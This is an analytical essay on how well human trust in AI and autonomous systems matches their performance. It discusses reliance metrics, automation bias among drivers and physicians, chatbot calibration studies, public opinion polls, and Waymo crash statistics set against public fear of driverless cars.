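A signed gap shows the direction of the error, which a trust score alone cannot. But the result depends heavily on *M*. The researchers set its starting value at 0.925, the underlying model's score on MMLU, a general test of knowledge. One participant in the legal task began with an estimated trust of 0.658, a gap of −0.267, so the testbed classed this person as under-trusting before the conversation started. All fifteen sessions began with under-trust for the same reason. If *M* had started at 0.70, the gap would have been −0.042 and the testbed would have classed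 the same participant as well calibrated.

Ding and colleagues identify this as a flaw in their design, because a general test score is not evidence about the task at hand. The two numbers are also not comparable, even on the same scale from 0 to 1, because one comes from a questionnaire about attitudes and the other from exam questions.

Timing caused another false alarm, because well-calibrated trust can only reflect evidence that a person has had a chance to see. Later in the same session, the observer recorded a flaw in an answer that the participant had not yet seen. *M* fell to 0.492 while the participant's estimated trust was still 0.876, so the gap jumped to 0.384, which counted as serious over-trust. At the next step, after the participant had seen the answer, their estimated trust fell to 0.650.

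### Two ratios for following advice

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, avoid the need for a common scale by looking at individual decisions whose correct answers they know. The person first answers alone, then sees the AI's advice and gives a final answer. The researchers leave out cases in which the first answer matches the advice, because, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) also explains, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or on their own judgement. For the remaining cases they calculate two ratios:

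- Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the person switches to the AI's answer, out of those in which the person was wrong and the AI was right.
- Relative self-reliance is the share of cases in which the person keeps their own answer, out of those in which the person was right and the AI was wrong.

Both would be 1 for someone who always made the right choice. Suppose a person disagrees with an AI in 30 cases. The AI is right in 20 of them, and she is right in the other 10. She then reads a warning that the AI makes mistakes and goes through 30 similar cases.

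| | Before the warning | After the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Switches to the AI's right answer (of 20) | 16 | 10 |
| Keeps her own right answer (of 10) | 3 | 6 |
| Relative AI reliance | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Relative self-reliance | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Correct final answers (of 30) | 19 | 16 |

The warning reduced her over-reliance: she now gives up a right answer four times instead of seven. But she also rejects good advice ten times instead of four, so she ends up with three fewer correct answers. A researcher who measured only over-reliance would miss this loss and conclude that the warning helped.

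Before the warning, she switched in 80% of the cases where the AI was right and 70% of those where it was wrong. Afterwards she switched in 50% and 40%. The difference is ten percentage points both times, so she follows less advice overall but is no better at telling good advice from bad. If the warning had taught her to recognise some of the AI's mistakes, she might have made 16 correct switches and kept 6 right answers, for a total of 22.

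Whether the warning did harm also depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If being talked out of a right answer is more than twice as bad as missing a correction, she is better off after the warning, even though she gets fewer answers right. That could be true of a doctor who has correctly decided against a dangerous operation.

Schemmer and colleagues used the ratios in an experiment with 200 people, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Everyone received advice from an AI, and half also saw which words had influenced it. Trust was almost the same with these explanations (4.40 out of 7) as without them (4.45). Relative self-reliance also hardly changed (71.9% and 69.5%), but relative AI reliance rose from 29.6% to 38.9%, an increase on the edge of statistical significance that a trust questionnaire alone would not have shown.

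Without explanations, people switched to the AI's answer in an average of about 30% of the cases where it was right and 28% of those where it was wrong. This suggests that they were stubborn more than discerning, so the figures don't really support Schemmer and colleagues' view that the high self-reliance in this group is a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. With explanations, the figures were about 39% and 31%, a modest improvement. The researchers had chosen the reviews so that the AI was right only half the time, although its normal accuracy was 86%.

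A single combined score would hide such patterns. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised an overall score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But they also led people to follow the AI more often, and the increase was about as large when the AI was wrong as when it was right, with no statistically detectable difference. If an AI is right more often than wrong, following it more often raises this kind of score, even when people do so regardless of whether it is right.

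The two ratios also have limits. They judge decisions by their outcomes, so they are open to Guo and colleagues' objection that a person may follow wrong advice for good reasons. They also require people to commit to an answer before seeing the advice. Few people do this when they ask a chatbot a question, and doing it may make them more careful than usual. Finally, most of the evidence comes from people with no special knowledge of the task, who were the participants in 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed. Seven of the studies used a simulated AI.

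### Why national polls cannot show calibration

If 40% of adults in a national poll say they trust AI, nobody can tell whether that is too many, because the question does not name a system or a task whose performance anyone could check. A rise to 50% would not answer that question either, because the public may have become more gullible or the systems may have improved faster than their reputation.

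Average trust can also look calibrated when no individual's trust is. Suppose a system is right 60% of the time, but half the public believes it is right 90% of the time and the other half believes it is right 30% of the time. The average belief is 60%, which matches the system's accuracy, but everyone is off by 30 percentage points.

Comparing informed people with uninformed ones doesn't show which group's trust is closer to the right level. Lai and colleagues found that Chinese respondents with greater AI literacy trusted AI more. In Zhou and colleagues' American sample, people with a poorer understanding of chatbots trusted them more, at least when they had seen only a standard disclaimer. Both findings may be correct, since the two teams asked different questions and studied different populations.

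A benchmark for public trust would have to specify a system, its version and the task it performs. Respondents would estimate something researchers can check, such as how many of 100 typical questions about medicines a chatbot answers correctly. Independent testers would then measure the same thing. The survey would need to include several systems of different quality to see whether people can tell better systems from worse ones, and researchers would have to repeat the tests after major updates.

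Suppose chatbot A answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and chatbot B answers 60. At first, everyone guesses that each would get 80 right. One group then reads a general warning about chatbots, and another reads the test results for each.

| | Estimate for A (true figure 90) | Estimate for B (true figure 60) | Average estimate | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reading anything | 80 | 80 | 80 | 15 |
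| After a general warning | 70 | 70 | 70 | 15 |
| After the test results | 85 | 65 | 75 | 5 |

An ordinary poll would show that both texts lowered trust, and that the general warning lowered it more. Researchers have to compare people's answers with the true figures to see that the warning did not improve accuracy, while the test results cut the average error by two-thirds.

Researchers should ask people who are subject to a system, but don't operate it, to estimate how well the whole arrangement works. For example, a benefits claimant could estimate how many of 100 claims the office decides wrongly and how many of those mistakes it corrects on appeal. Auditors could check both figures, but only by re-examining a sample of claims. Some grounds for trust, such as whether the maker has good motives or whether a loss of privacy is acceptable, have no true figure to compare estimates with, so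 a benchmark would have to leave them out.

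## When do people trust autonomous systems too much?

Researchers have compared how much people trust or rely on emergency robots, partly automated cars, medical advice and chatbots with how well each performs. Some people relied on systems that failed without knowing about the fault, while others knew and relied on them anyway. Publishing information about a fault mainly helps people who did not already know about it.

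### A guide robot in a staged fire

In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) staged a fire for 26 volunteers. A robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" first led each volunteer to a conference room. Half of them saw it navigate badly, going into the wrong room and circling twice before it found the right one (Georgia Tech Research Institute, *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?*, 2016). The researchers then filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, the robot was pointing to an exit at the back of the building, away from the signposted doorway they had come in by. All 26 followed the robot, including those who had seen it navigate badly.

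The 13 people who had seen the robot get lost knew it could make mistakes. The researchers had expected them to ignore it, because people in earlier simulations without a realistic emergency stopped trusting a robot after it made mistakes. The researchers suggest that time pressure made the robot an "authority figure".

The volunteers may have had other reasons to follow the robot. According to the Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*, the researchers suggested that the volunteers may have sensed no real danger, followed out of politeness, or thought they had to follow to complete the experiment. A hidden researcher was steering the robot, and there were only 13 volunteers, most of them students. Even if a fifth of all people would refuse to follow such a robot, a group of 13 would contain no refusers about 5% of the time. Following the robot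 was also not clearly a mistake, since a robot that confuses two conference rooms may still lead people to the right fire exit.

The researchers' smaller follow-up tests avoid this last objection. In one, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and most people still did not leave the way they had come in. Volunteers questioned the robot only when it made obvious errors during the emergency, so what they saw while deciding seems to have mattered more than what they had learned a few minutes before.

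In *Characterizing Evacuee Behavior during a Robot-Guided Evacuation* (2023), Nayyar, Paik and colleagues later set off a smoke alarm during an experiment without warning the participants. About 95% followed a robot to a distant, less familiar exit. This confirms that people readily follow such robots, but it shows over-trust only if the robot's exit was the worse choice.

### Drivers who stop watching the road

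Many new cars can steer and control their own speed while the driver watches the road and stays ready to take over. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated two fatal crashes from 2024 in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026). In both, a car using BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free system, hit a stationary vehicle at more than 70 mph. Neither the driver nor the car braked.

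In San Antonio, Texas, the driver had a clear line of sight to the stopped car for about 12 seconds. A camera tracking his gaze recorded that he looked at the road for a total of only one second in the last five, in three glances of 0.4 seconds or less. He spent the rest looking at the console, where he had been following directions to a charging station. The car had alerted him twice in the last 30 seconds for looking away too long. But even a very short glance at the road reset the timer, so he could look elsewhere most of the time without setting off another alert.

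The driver in the other crash, in Philadelphia, was probably looking at a phone she held at the top of the steering wheel. The camera system could not tell this apart from looking at the road. She had also been drinking and was driving about 27 mph over the speed limit, so trust in the automation is only part of the explanation.

The NTSB concludes that unfamiliarity with the system played no part in these crashes or in similar crashes it investigated earlier. This is plausible for the San Antonio driver, who had bought the car new and driven it more than 11,000 miles. The evidence from Philadelphia is much weaker, because the investigators never interviewed the driver and could not establish how well she knew the system.

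Both drivers may also have been unaware that Ford had designed the cruise control not to slow down, at speeds above 65 mph, for a vehicle that its sensors had never detected moving. Ford told drivers in the owner's manual to keep their eyes on the road at all times, but did not mention this limit, which was one of the best reasons to do so.

Experience can make overtrust worse. The NTSB describes how drivers learn from uneventful trips that the car can handle certain situations alone, and then stop paying attention. Suppose a system fails dangerously once every 50,000 miles on average. A driver who has covered 11,000 miles has about an 80% chance of never having seen a failure. Her trust would fit her experience but still be too high for a system that needs constant supervision. Published failure rates could help because they combine the experience of many drivers.

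But knowing that a failure is possible does not make a person good at spotting it. The NTSB cites two laboratory experiments in which people watched short clips of driving. In one, half the clips contained a hazard, and people needed less than half a second of footage to judge 80% of the clips correctly. In the other, only 1% of the clips contained a hazard, and people missed 57% of the sudden, obvious hazards. Neither experiment involved automation. If the same holds for people supervising a car, improving the car will make its failures rarer but also make drivers worse at catching those that remain.

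Crash investigations cannot show how common over-reliance is, because they leave out trips that ended safely. Other research that NTSB cites suggests it is common. In one study of everyday driving, people using systems that required hands on the wheel received a first warning for taking them off every 3.2 miles on average. In a survey of owners of three manufacturers' systems, between 12% and 52%, depending on the manufacturer, were comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving. None of these systems was fully self-driving, so at least some owners seem to have had a false belief that better information might correct. This kind of over-reliance doesn't arise in driverless taxis, where passengers have nothing to supervise.

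### Doctors who accept wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it. Experimenters usually test for it by planting errors in the advice.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in which 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. This group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, while the group with unaltered recommendations scored 84.9%. The gap was 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment.

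All the physicians had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically, so they knew that language models make mistakes, but not which recommendations were wrong. But the trial cannot show how much harm the wrong advice did, because it had no group that worked without AI. Part of the gap may exist because correct advice helped the other group.

According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, an article on medical education, a study of 223 health professionals found that wrong recommendations from an AI system lowered their diagnostic accuracy significantly below what it was without AI. Some of them must have given up answers that they would have got right alone.

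Professional experience offers some protection against trusting AI too much. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a study in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale. The radiologists were shown suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the product seem credible, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

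| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Ten correct suggestions in a row are weak evidence of reliability, because a system that is wrong one time in ten would produce such a run about 35% of the time. A published error rate might therefore have made the radiologists more careful. But many of them rated the mammogram wrongly even though they had it in front of them.

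One reason may be that checking a system's output takes effort. According to the article on medical education, people defer to an AI system more when its output is harder to verify. Deferring is sometimes reasonable. A physician who fully works through every case herself saves no time by using the system, and if it is nearly always right, she may do more good by spending that time on another patient. But she cannot tell in advance which recommendations need checking.

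Information about individual cases might help prevent excessive trust. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 AI-trained physicians recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, with planted errors in three of six cases. Physicians who also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and a traffic-light rating for each recommendation scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who did not. They saw both together, so it is impossible to tell how much of the improvement came from the benchmark accuracy.

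Results from real clinics are more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial, looked for signs that physicians were simply adopting a chatbot's assessments. If they were, their clinical notes should have differed from those of physicians who worked without it, but a statistical classifier could barely tell the two sets apart. This is good evidence against wholesale copying, though the comparison could easily have missed a few bad decisions in cases where the chatbot was wrong.

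Physicians can also use AI too little. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, ran a trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases with or without a language model. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* gives the median scores as 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians who worked without it, so those who had the model must have rejected much useful advice or failed to get it from the model.

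Trials with planted errors also exaggerate how much over-reliance reduces accuracy when models are usually right. In the 2025 trial, physicians put the correct diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases when their recommendations were unaltered, and in 76.1% when three of the six contained planted errors. If the second group did as well as the first on its three unaltered recommendations, it was right in about 62% of the cases with planted errors. With errors in half of the recommendations, the loss is about 14 points. If only one recommendation in twenty were wrong, and physicians were no more easily misled by it, the loss would be about 1.4 points.

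### Fluent answers from chatbots

People who ask a chatbot a question usually have only its wording to judge the answer by. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested how well 301 people in the United States could judge such answers. Each person saw 40 questions with a language model's answer, usually with an explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was right. The models, GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o-mini, answered between 50% and 63% of the questions correctly, and people mostly overestimated the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions.

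The researchers measured calibration by grouping answers by people's confidence and comparing average confidence with accuracy in each group. The expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of answers in each group. For example, a person might be 90% confident in 30 answers and get 60% of them right, and be 60% confident in another ten and get 50% right. Her error would be (30/40 × 0.30) + (10/40 × 0.10) = 0.25.

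They also measured discrimination, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. People scored about 0.59 to 0.60 when they read the models' ordinary explanations, while the models' internal probabilities for their answers scored between 0.75 and 0.78. The internal probabilities therefore contained useful information about which answers were likely to be wrong, but little of it reached the reader.

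In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length of the explanations and how certain they sounded. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median length of 115 words and its short ones 34. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their discrimination between the two averaged 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when they saw no explanation, only a statement such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]".

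Here people did lack information about the model's confidence, and they used it when they got it. The researchers selected responses whose wording matched the model's internal confidence, such as "I am not sure" when that confidence was low. With these responses, people's estimates were better calibrated and they could more easily tell right answers from wrong ones.

Yet their answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve, because few of them knew enough to correct the model. Across the multiple-choice experiments, people chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. They overestimated the model's accuracy, but following it was still usually their best option.

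The size of this overestimate is now out of date. Steyvers and colleagues chose questions to cover a wide range of model confidence, which made their set harder than an ordinary sample, and models have improved a lot since then. The multiple-choice questions came from MMLU, a general knowledge test on which the model in the CRiDiT testbed scored 92.5%. Someone who expects a chatbot to get 75% of MMLU questions right would have over-trusted the chatbots in the study on the selected questions, but would under-trust the newer model on the full test. The study is therefore poor evidence that people today overestimate chatbots on general knowledge.

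People may well still have difficulty spotting wrong answers, since a model's higher score doesn't make its remaining mistakes look less convincing. Moore (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found that recent models' confidence still exceeds their accuracy on average. They are most overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on the easiest. A user who trusts a confident tone would be misled mostly by answers to hard questions, which are also the ones she is least able to check.

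### Are people who know less about AI more trusting?

If over-trust came from general ignorance about AI, the people who know least about it should trust it most. In *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) found that people who knew less about AI were more inclined to use it, though they didn't measure trust. Most of their seven studies tested knowledge of AI with multiple-choice questions instead of asking people how much they thought they knew.

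In one study, 234 undergraduates took a 25-question test and then rated how they would use a chatbot for four writing assignments, from not at all (1) to submitting its text unchanged (5). Students who scored higher on the test planned to use the chatbot slightly less, with each additional correct answer going with a rating 0.05 points lower. Other studies found the same pattern in how often people said they had used AI in the previous six months and in comparisons of 27 countries. The link is weak among individuals, as test scores accounted for about 5% of the variation in the students' ratings and between 0.5% and 10% in three larger samples.

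Tully and colleagues attribute the pattern to a sense of magic. People who don't know how a program can write a poem are more likely to feel awe when it does, and this makes them more eager to use it. For tasks that don't seem to require distinctly human qualities, people who knew more about AI were instead more willing to use it.

These studies do not show that people who know little about AI trust it too much, because the researchers did not compare anyone's use of a system with how well it worked. People with lower scores rated AI as less capable and feared it more. An American Marketing Association summary, *Those Who Know Less About AI Are More Likely to Adopt It* (2025), warns that marketing AI as magical may lead consumers to overestimate it. Some advertising may have that effect, but in these studies the people most inclined to see AI as magical did not rate its abilities highest.

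The result may also depend on the test. Downes argues in *AI Is for the Ignorant* that it depends entirely on how the researchers define AI literacy. The students' test covered where companies use algorithms, how these work, good practice and regulation. Someone could do well on it without knowing how often a particular chatbot gets medical questions wrong, which she would need to know to judge its advice. Surveys that measure trust directly do not agree either. In Lai and colleagues' Chinese survey, people with greater AI literacy trusted AI more. Teaching people how AI works could therefore make some less eager to use it and others more trusting, without bringing either group closer to the right level of trust.

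## How much public fear of autonomous systems is unnecessary?

Fear of an autonomous system is unnecessary when it exceeds what the best available evidence about the risk supports. Many Americans tell pollsters they are uneasy about AI, but judging whether their unease is excessive also requires a count of how often the thing they fear happens. Researchers have made such a count for driverless taxis, but nobody has a comparable one for job losses or loss of control over AI.

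### What people say they fear

Someone may be happy to ride in a driverless car but distrust the company that runs it, or trust both and still worry about what AI will do to the country.

Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) mostly concerns companies and society. It reports that 39% of US adults think AI does more harm than good, 9% think it does more good, and 52% see equal amounts of both. Gallup's *Trust in Businesses' Use of AI Improves Slightly* (2025), based on a survey of 3,007 respondents, put the share who saw more harm at 31%. Harici's *US public trust in artificial intelligence drops as concern over job losses* (2026) dates the new survey to 4 to 11 May but wrongly assigns the 31% to 2023, which makes opinion seem to have worsened steadily. The 2023 figure was 40%, so opinion improved by 2025 and then fell back almost to its 2023 level.

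NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) and *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, a University of Wisconsin–Madison survey by Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026), also contain answers from autumn 2025. More recent answers come from Quinnipiac University (2026) and Verasight's *No clear majority of Americans say AI's benefits outweigh its risks* (2026).

| Poll | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
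| NORC, 7–9 November 2025, 1,090 adults | "In general, how much do you trust the information provided by AI?" | 50% a lot or some |
| Gallup, May 2026 | "How much do you trust businesses to use artificial intelligence responsibly?" | 27% a lot or some |
| NORC, same survey | Whether AI will make US society better or worse over the next 20 years | 54% worse, 37% better |
| Eom and colleagues, 7–16 October 2025, 2,519 adults | "How risky do you think artificial intelligence will be for" society, and "you personally" | Top two of five points: 48.6% for society, 24.1% personally |
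| Verasight, 13–18 May 2026, 1,000 adults | "On balance, the benefits of AI outweigh the risks." | 35% agree, 37% disagree, 27% neither |
| Quinnipiac University, published 30 March 2026 | Whether AI will do more good or more harm in "your day-to-day life" | 55% more harm, 34% more good |

Americans are more willing to trust what AI tells them than to trust businesses with AI. Half of respondents gave a trusting answer when NORC asked about a vaguely defined product, but only about a quarter did when Gallup asked about businesses.

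Poll results also depend on the wording of the question. In Quinnipiac's poll, 55% chose harm over good, compared with 39% in Gallup's, but Gallup let people say that AI does equal amounts of good and harm, and just over half did. Among those who took a side, 81% chose harm in Gallup's poll and only 62% in Quinnipiac's. Quinnipiac also asked specifically about people's own daily lives, while Gallup did not.

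The Wisconsin answers do hint at some misjudgement. On the five-point scale, people put the risk at 3.5 for society, 3.2 for "the average American" and 2.8 for themselves. The average member of a representative sample is an average American, so respondents as a group either underestimate the risk to themselves or overestimate the risk to everyone else, and the survey doesn't show which.

### Driverless taxis: the crashes and the fear

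Waymo runs taxis with no human driver in several US cities. The best independent figures on their safety come from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that car insurers fund. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) compares about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 with about 222 billion miles that people drove in the same places. Per mile, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes of the kind a person would normally report to the police, and 81% fewer injury crashes. Waymo's 64 police-reportable crashes work out to about 1.3 per million miles, which implies about 4 per million for human drivers.

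Peer-reviewed evidence supports this. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, Kusano and colleagues (2025) studied 56.7 million driverless miles and found significantly fewer crashes with injuries, airbag deployment and suspected serious injuries than among human drivers. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections were 96% less frequent, and none of the eleven crash types was significantly more common. Kusano works for Waymo, so the similar IIHS result is a useful check. Waymo's newest figures, summarised by EVwire (2026), cover 220 million miles to March 2026. They show 45 fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 94% (about 3 crashes instead of 48).

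Most Americans are still uncomfortable with the idea of riding in a driverless car. In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults from 17 to 23 February 2026, 71% said they would be not too or not at all comfortable riding in one, and 43% chose "not at all" (Bishop, 2026, *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car*). The motoring organisation AAA asks directly about fear, and in its 2025 survey six in ten US drivers were afraid to ride in a self-driving vehicle (Puma, *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists*).

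Discomfort doesn't necessarily reflect a belief about crashes, so neither survey shows that people are mistaken. YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2026) comes closer to showing this. From 1 to 5 May 2026, YouGov asked 1,112 US citizens which kind of car was "currently safer to ride in". 65% chose a car driven by an average person and 7% a driverless car, while 12% saw no difference and 15% were unsure. If the driverless car is a Waymo in one of the cities that IIHS studied, the opposite of the 65%'s view is probably true. Asked about a pedestrian at a crosswalk, 61% thought the average person's car was safer, although Kusano and colleagues found that Waymos had significantly fewer pedestrian injury crashes.

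USC Schaeffer Center's *Rise of the Machines* (2026) reports a survey of 1,280 Los Angeles County residents conducted between 20 February and 10 May 2026. Only 9% considered driverless vehicles safe or very safe from accidents, although IIHS found that these vehicles had 71% fewer crashes in the city. But ratings were also low for Uber and Lyft (12%, not a statistically significant difference) and for private cars (27%). Some of the apparent fear of driverless cars may therefore be fear of Los Angeles traffic in general. Residents were also somewhat more likely to feel safe from harassment or crime in a driverless taxi (23%) than in an Uber or Lyft (17%).

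People who have taken a driverless ride are much less afraid than those who haven't. Batur and Pendyala (2026), in *America meets the self-driving car*, surveyed 8,567 US adults in February and March 2026. Among those who had ridden in a driverless car, 72% said they would be comfortable riding alone, against 21% of the rest. A good ride may have reassured them, but frightened people are also less likely to try one. Riders may be closer to the right level of trust than other people, but a single ride is very weak evidence of safety. A car ten times as crash-prone as the average human driver would still finish a five-mile trip without a police-reportable crash 99.98% of the time.

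### What the crash comparison leaves out

Kusano and colleagues matched their human benchmark to the vehicle types, road types and places in which Waymo operated. Their result is therefore useful to a passenger in Phoenix but is little evidence of how safe a driverless car would be on an icy country road. Waymo's advantage also varied by city. IIHS found 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco, and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

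Waymo's record also doesn't carry over to other companies. Companies must report crashes to the federal government but not mileage, and Jang (2026) points out in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* that only a few publish it. IIHS attributed 70 of the police-reportable crashes it found to Cruise, Zoox and others, but could not calculate a crash rate for any of them. Crash rates can differ greatly between systems. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driverless system, in simulation and on a track. It crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as the average human driver. Fear of driverless cars is therefore less unreasonable than Waymo's figures suggest when people don't know which company's car they will get.

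The average human driver is also a debatable standard, because the average includes people who are drunk or half asleep. In YouGov's poll, 72% thought a car they drove themselves would be safer than a driverless one. To match Waymo's record, those people would have to crash less than a third as often as the average driver. Some careful people probably do, but it is hard to believe that 72% do. Slotkin (2026), in *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*, blames the slow adoption of driverless cars on this illusion of being above average. Streetsblog USA (2026), by contrast, objects that the human standard is far too low.

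Insurance data suggest that Waymo's good record isn't simply due to its cars being new. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Waymo had 86% fewer property-damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims than recent human-driven cars with modern driver assistance.

Deaths are harder to compare because they are rare. Suppose human drivers have one fatal crash per 100 million miles, which is close to the US average. If Waymo's cars were exactly as deadly, there would still be a 61% chance of no fatal crash in the IIHS study's 50 million miles. Over 220 million miles the chance falls to 11%, so the evidence is improving. Waymos have been in fatal crashes, as InsideEVs notes, and one struck a child near a Santa Monica school, which led to a federal investigation. Past mileage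 also can't rule out a bad software update that affects the whole fleet on the same day, a kind of failure that human drivers don't have.

Driverless cars have lower injury figures partly because they often have nobody inside to hurt. About half of the driverless crashes in Jang's data involved a car with no passenger. Someone was injured in 14% of the crashes with an empty driverless car, 44% of those with an occupied one, and 66% of those with a human driver. Jang calculates that empty cars account for about 42% of the apparent gap in severity. If every driverless car had been occupied, the share of driverless crashes causing injury would have been roughly 1.6 times as high. Applying that ratio to the IIHS result lowers the reduction in injury crashes from 81% to about 70%. Most of the advantage therefore remains, although the correction is rough because Jang's crashes include other companies'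 cars and trips with passengers may differ from empty trips in route and time of day.

Pedestrians, unlike passengers, don't choose the risk of a driverless car. Only 22% of Batur and Pendyala's respondents were comfortable walking or cycling near one. The injury figures for pedestrians and cyclists are reassuring, but a lower total doesn't settle whether a company should have been free to experiment on their street. In rear-end crashes, too, the harm may fall on somebody else. Jang found that in the more serious ones, driverless cars hit the vehicle in front only about an eighth as often as they were hit from behind, whereas the two are equally common for human drivers. This would be less impressive if driverless cars were braking abruptly and causing other vehicles to hit them, although Jang's data show no sign of that.

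### Why people reject a better machine, or prefer a worse one

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey coined the term "algorithm aversion" in a 2015 paper of that name. Their participants could stake a bonus on a statistical model's forecasts or on a human's, which in some experiments were their own. One task was to forecast how well students would do in business school. People who had watched the model make forecasts were less likely to choose it than people who had not, even when they had seen it beat the human. They lost confidence faster in a model that erred than in a person who made the same kind of mistake.

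Logg, Minson and Moore reported the opposite in *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019). They gave participants identical advice on tasks such as guessing a stranger's weight from a photograph. Some thought the advice came from an algorithm, and others thought it came from people. Participants moved their estimates further towards the advice when they thought it came from an algorithm. This preference weakened when the alternative was their own judgement. National security professionals who forecast for a living gave the algorithm's advice less weight than laypeople did, and were less accurate as a result.

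The two findings are compatible, because Logg and colleagues' participants had not watched the algorithm make mistakes. Qin, Zhou and colleagues combined 163 studies in *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* (2025) and concluded that people prefer AI for tasks where they think it is more capable than a human and see no need for personal treatment. If either condition fails, they tend to prefer the human. That would explain why the same person might welcome a program that detects fraud but refuse one that offers therapy.

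A taxi ride needs little personal treatment, so on this account attitudes should depend mainly on how well people think the car drives. Gallup finds that Americans still believe AI drives worse than people do, though the share saying so has fallen by seven percentage points since 2023. But Auto Dealer Today's *Trust of Autonomous Cars Not Automatic* (2026) reports that JD Power's index of comfort with automated vehicles and interest in buying them stayed at 39 out of 100, even as awareness grew.

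Most people are also worse informed than Dietvorst's participants, who saw the model's successes as well as its mistakes. Newspaper readers hear about the crash in Santa Monica but not about the million uneventful trips. Someone who judges from such reports may be reasoning sensibly from a badly skewed sample, and the obvious remedy is to report crash figures per mile.

Dietvorst and colleagues found in a 2018 follow-up that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. This may be why three in four of Batur and Pendyala's respondents wanted to be able to take manual control of a driverless car if something went wrong. Having that option might well reduce fear, but it would probably not reduce crashes, given how badly people supervise partly automated cars.

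### When a fear can be called unnecessary

Dietvorst and colleagues could call aversion an error because they knew how accurate the model was. Making the same judgement outside the laboratory requires comparing how often a person expects a system to cause harm with how often that system does so in similar conditions. Researchers can call the fear unnecessary only if the expected rate exceeds the measured rate by more than the measurement's uncertainty. Severity also matters, since a small chance of catastrophe can justify more fear than a large chance of minor damage.

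A Phoenix resident who believes that a Waymo is more likely to crash than an average driver is factually mistaken, so that part of the fear is unnecessary. A resident who accepts the crash figures but hates the thought of being alone in the car during an emergency has made no factual mistake. When YouGov asked about the disadvantages of driverless taxis, the most common answers were technical malfunctions and job losses for human drivers, at 59% each, and 49% chose the lack of human assistance. Crash rates are relevant only to the worry about malfunctions.

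Surveys differ on which worry is most common. Jervis (2026), in *Brits lead the world in hating self-driving cars*, reports that Britons' greatest fear about driverless cars is job losses. But when the Greater London Authority asked Londoners what concerned them about using one, 48% named unexpected situations and 25% named job losses. People asked about using the vehicle may think first of their own safety. A government that published only crash statistics would address the Londoners' main concern better than the fear of job losses that Jervis reports.

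The test can't yet be applied to job losses in the whole economy, because there is no frequency to compare with the public's forecast. In Gallup's survey, 79% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of US jobs over the next ten years, up from 73% in 2025. Expert opinion doesn't provide a substitute. In a 2025 Pew Research Center report, 64% of the public and 39% of AI experts expected fewer jobs over 20 years. The public was more pessimistic, but its majority view is hard to call groundless when two in five experts shared it. A worker can also reasonably fear for her own job even if the total number of jobs grows, because the new ones may go to somebody else.

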